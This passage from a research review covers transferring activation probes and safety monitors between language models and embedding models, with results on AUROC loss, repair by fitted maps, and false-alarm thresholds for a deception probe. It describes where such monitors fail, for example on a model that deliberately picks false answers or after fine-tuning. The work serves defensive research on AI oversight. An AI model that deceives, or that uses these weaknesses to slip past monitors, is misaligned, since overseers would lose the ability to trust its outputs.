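Researchers have had most success with models that differ only in size or later training. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between two sizes each of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Model stitching means running the lower layers of one model, translating the resulting states, and finishing the computation in another model. Stitching the lower half of GPT-2 Small to the upper half of GPT-2 Medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's own loss (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 Medium's (2.77). The larger model's upper layers therefore couldn't make up for what the smaller model's states lacked.

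They also trained probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied them to translated states from the 160-million-parameter version. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model.

Steering directions transfer less consistently. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language, but the directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Bello, Das and colleagues also steered a larger Gemma model with directions from a smaller one in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025). They propose that linear maps exist between models that share a tokeniser and training data. Most pairs of models from different developers don't meet this condition. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success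 within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, using a map fitted to the models' output vectors.

Fine-tuning changes a model's coordinates much less, and the old probe may work without a map. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four pretrained models, then applied them unchanged to instruction-tuned versions and to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUROC was only 0.006 to 0.033 below that of new probes trained on the fine-tuned models.

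In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found more damage to probes in a larger set of tests on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Storing the model weights at lower precision rarely affected the probes. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile.

Duan then used the method derived above, fitting a map from the updated model's states to the original's on unlabelled prompts. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUROC. The personal-information probes, however, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of states didn't help, so the repair depended on pairing the two models' states for the same prompt.

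### Transfer between developers

Results are more mixed when the models come from different developers. Sudakov and colleagues transferred probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their learned maps gave average AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69. An earlier method, which fits a separate linear map for each pair of layers at the same relative depth, gave 0.59 to 0.61. The main results don't include probes trained from scratch on the target model, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer.

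Bakker and Louizos made that comparison without fitting a map. They ran every model on the same 300 or 600 reference texts and described each new state by its angles to the reference states. Rotating all of a model's states leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe trained on one model's angles can read another's. They joined the states from all layers into one vector, so they didn't need to pair layers. For each new model, they chose the probe that had transferred best among the other models, without using any labels from the new one.

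The table gives average AUROCs for six causal chat models from three developers, or four models from four developers for the maths task.

| What the probe predicts | Fresh ordinary probe | Fresh probe on angles | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
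| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Moving a probe to another model did not reduce its performance on MMLU, but reduced it by 0.16 on TruthfulQA. Most of the TruthfulQA drop came from Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate model on those questions. A probe trained on that model worked well, but every probe transferred to it performed close to chance.

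The transferred probes may partly read which option the model was about to choose. Probes for the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.983, and probes for the correct option transferred better to more accurate models. Such a probe would look like a truth probe on a model that usually answers correctly, but would fail on a model that deliberately chose a false answer.

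Transfer can also fail completely on a capable model. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred maths probe scored 0.524, while a fresh one scored about 0.785. The same model gave strong results on the trivia questions, so transfer can work for one property and fail for another.

### Translating text embeddings

Text embedding models turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search. Gorbett and Jana trained classifiers on vectors from one such model. To apply them to another developer's model, they fitted a map that translates its vectors into the first model's space. When they fitted the map on texts from the classification task, the classifiers' accuracy was 0.2 to 5.8 points lower than on their original model.

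They then fitted maps on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews. They conclude that most of the accuracy survives, but this overstates the result for some tasks. When the task was sorting questions by type, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 58–66%. Adding 128 texts from the task raised it to 81–87%. Shared texts should therefore resemble those the probe will read. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this, finding that models' states matched best on natural sentences and worst on lists of invented words.

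*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between embedding models with different backbones (the pretrained networks they are built on) without any paired texts. It learns to convert each model's vectors into a shared space and then into the other model's space. Training requires that a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and that translated vectors look like real ones. A later version, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations. Translating without paired texts could help if a developer had stored the old model's vectors but could no longer run the model. Otherwise, running the same texts through both models is simpler.

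Comparing embedding models with masked and causal backbones may not isolate the effect of the pretraining objective, because these models usually share a final stage of contrastive training, which could account for much of their similarity.

The probe transfers between language models described above all involve causal models, so they show the effects of changing size, developer or later training, but not of changing the objective. Gorbett and Jana cite a 2024 study in which Jiang and Li stitched GPT and BERT together, but stitching models is a different task from reusing a fixed probe. Weller and colleagues' matched Ettin encoders and decoders would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a truth probe on one model of a pair, translate the other model's states at the last word of each statement into the first model's space, and compare the probe's results with those of a fresh probe.

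### A threshold that doesn't carry over

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are deceptive, and a probe catches 60% of those. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 999,000 honest responses produce 9,990 false alarms. If the rate on a new model is 5% and the probe still catches 600 deceptive responses, the picture changes:

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
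|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% |
| 5% | 600 | 49,950 | 1.2% |

Reviewers would have to read about 84 alerts to find one deceptive response, compared with about 18 before.

AUROC may not reveal such a change, because it depends only on how the scores rank. If three deceptive responses score 5, 4 and 3 and two honest ones score 2 and 1, adding 3 to every score leaves the AUROC at 1. But a probe with a threshold of 2.5 would then flag both honest responses too. Leaving the term w · c out of the transferred probe would cause this kind of shift.

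A shift usually also changes how many deceptive responses the probe catches. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive responses are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold gives the 1% false-alarm rate and 60% catch rate above. Raising all scores by 0.68 increases the false-alarm rate to 5% and the catch rate to 83%, so 1.6% of alerts are right. Lowering them by 0.68 reduces the catch rate to 33%. The AUROC is about 0.97 before and after either shift.

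Tsatsos's results show a similar problem in practice. On prompts from OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, moving the probes to DeepSeek's versions changed their AUROC by −0.015 to +0.042. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 29–42%.

Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore a probe's usefulness. In Duan's study, the harmfulness probes' AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024 after an update, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

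### What to recheck on a new model

Resetting the threshold takes fairly little work. If deception is as rare as in the example, a developer can run the new model on ordinary requests and choose the score that only 1% of responses exceed. With 10,000 responses, the standard error of that rate is about 0.1 percentage points. The responses need to resemble those the model gives in real use, since Tsatsos found that a threshold catching 90% of unsafe prompts in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% in another.

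The other checks need labelled examples from the new model:

- **Catch rate:** how many of the new model's own deceptive responses the probe detects at the new threshold, separately for each kind of deception that matters.
- **A fresh probe:** whether a probe trained on the new model does much better. If it does, the map is at fault. If both fail, the property may not be linearly readable at that layer and position.
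- **Layer and token position:** whether the old choices still work, tested on separate validation data.
- **Simpler explanations:** whether the probe still beats a classifier that reads only the text, and whether it detects falsehood when the model chooses a false answer.

Transferring a probe can therefore save the labels needed for training, but not those needed for testing.
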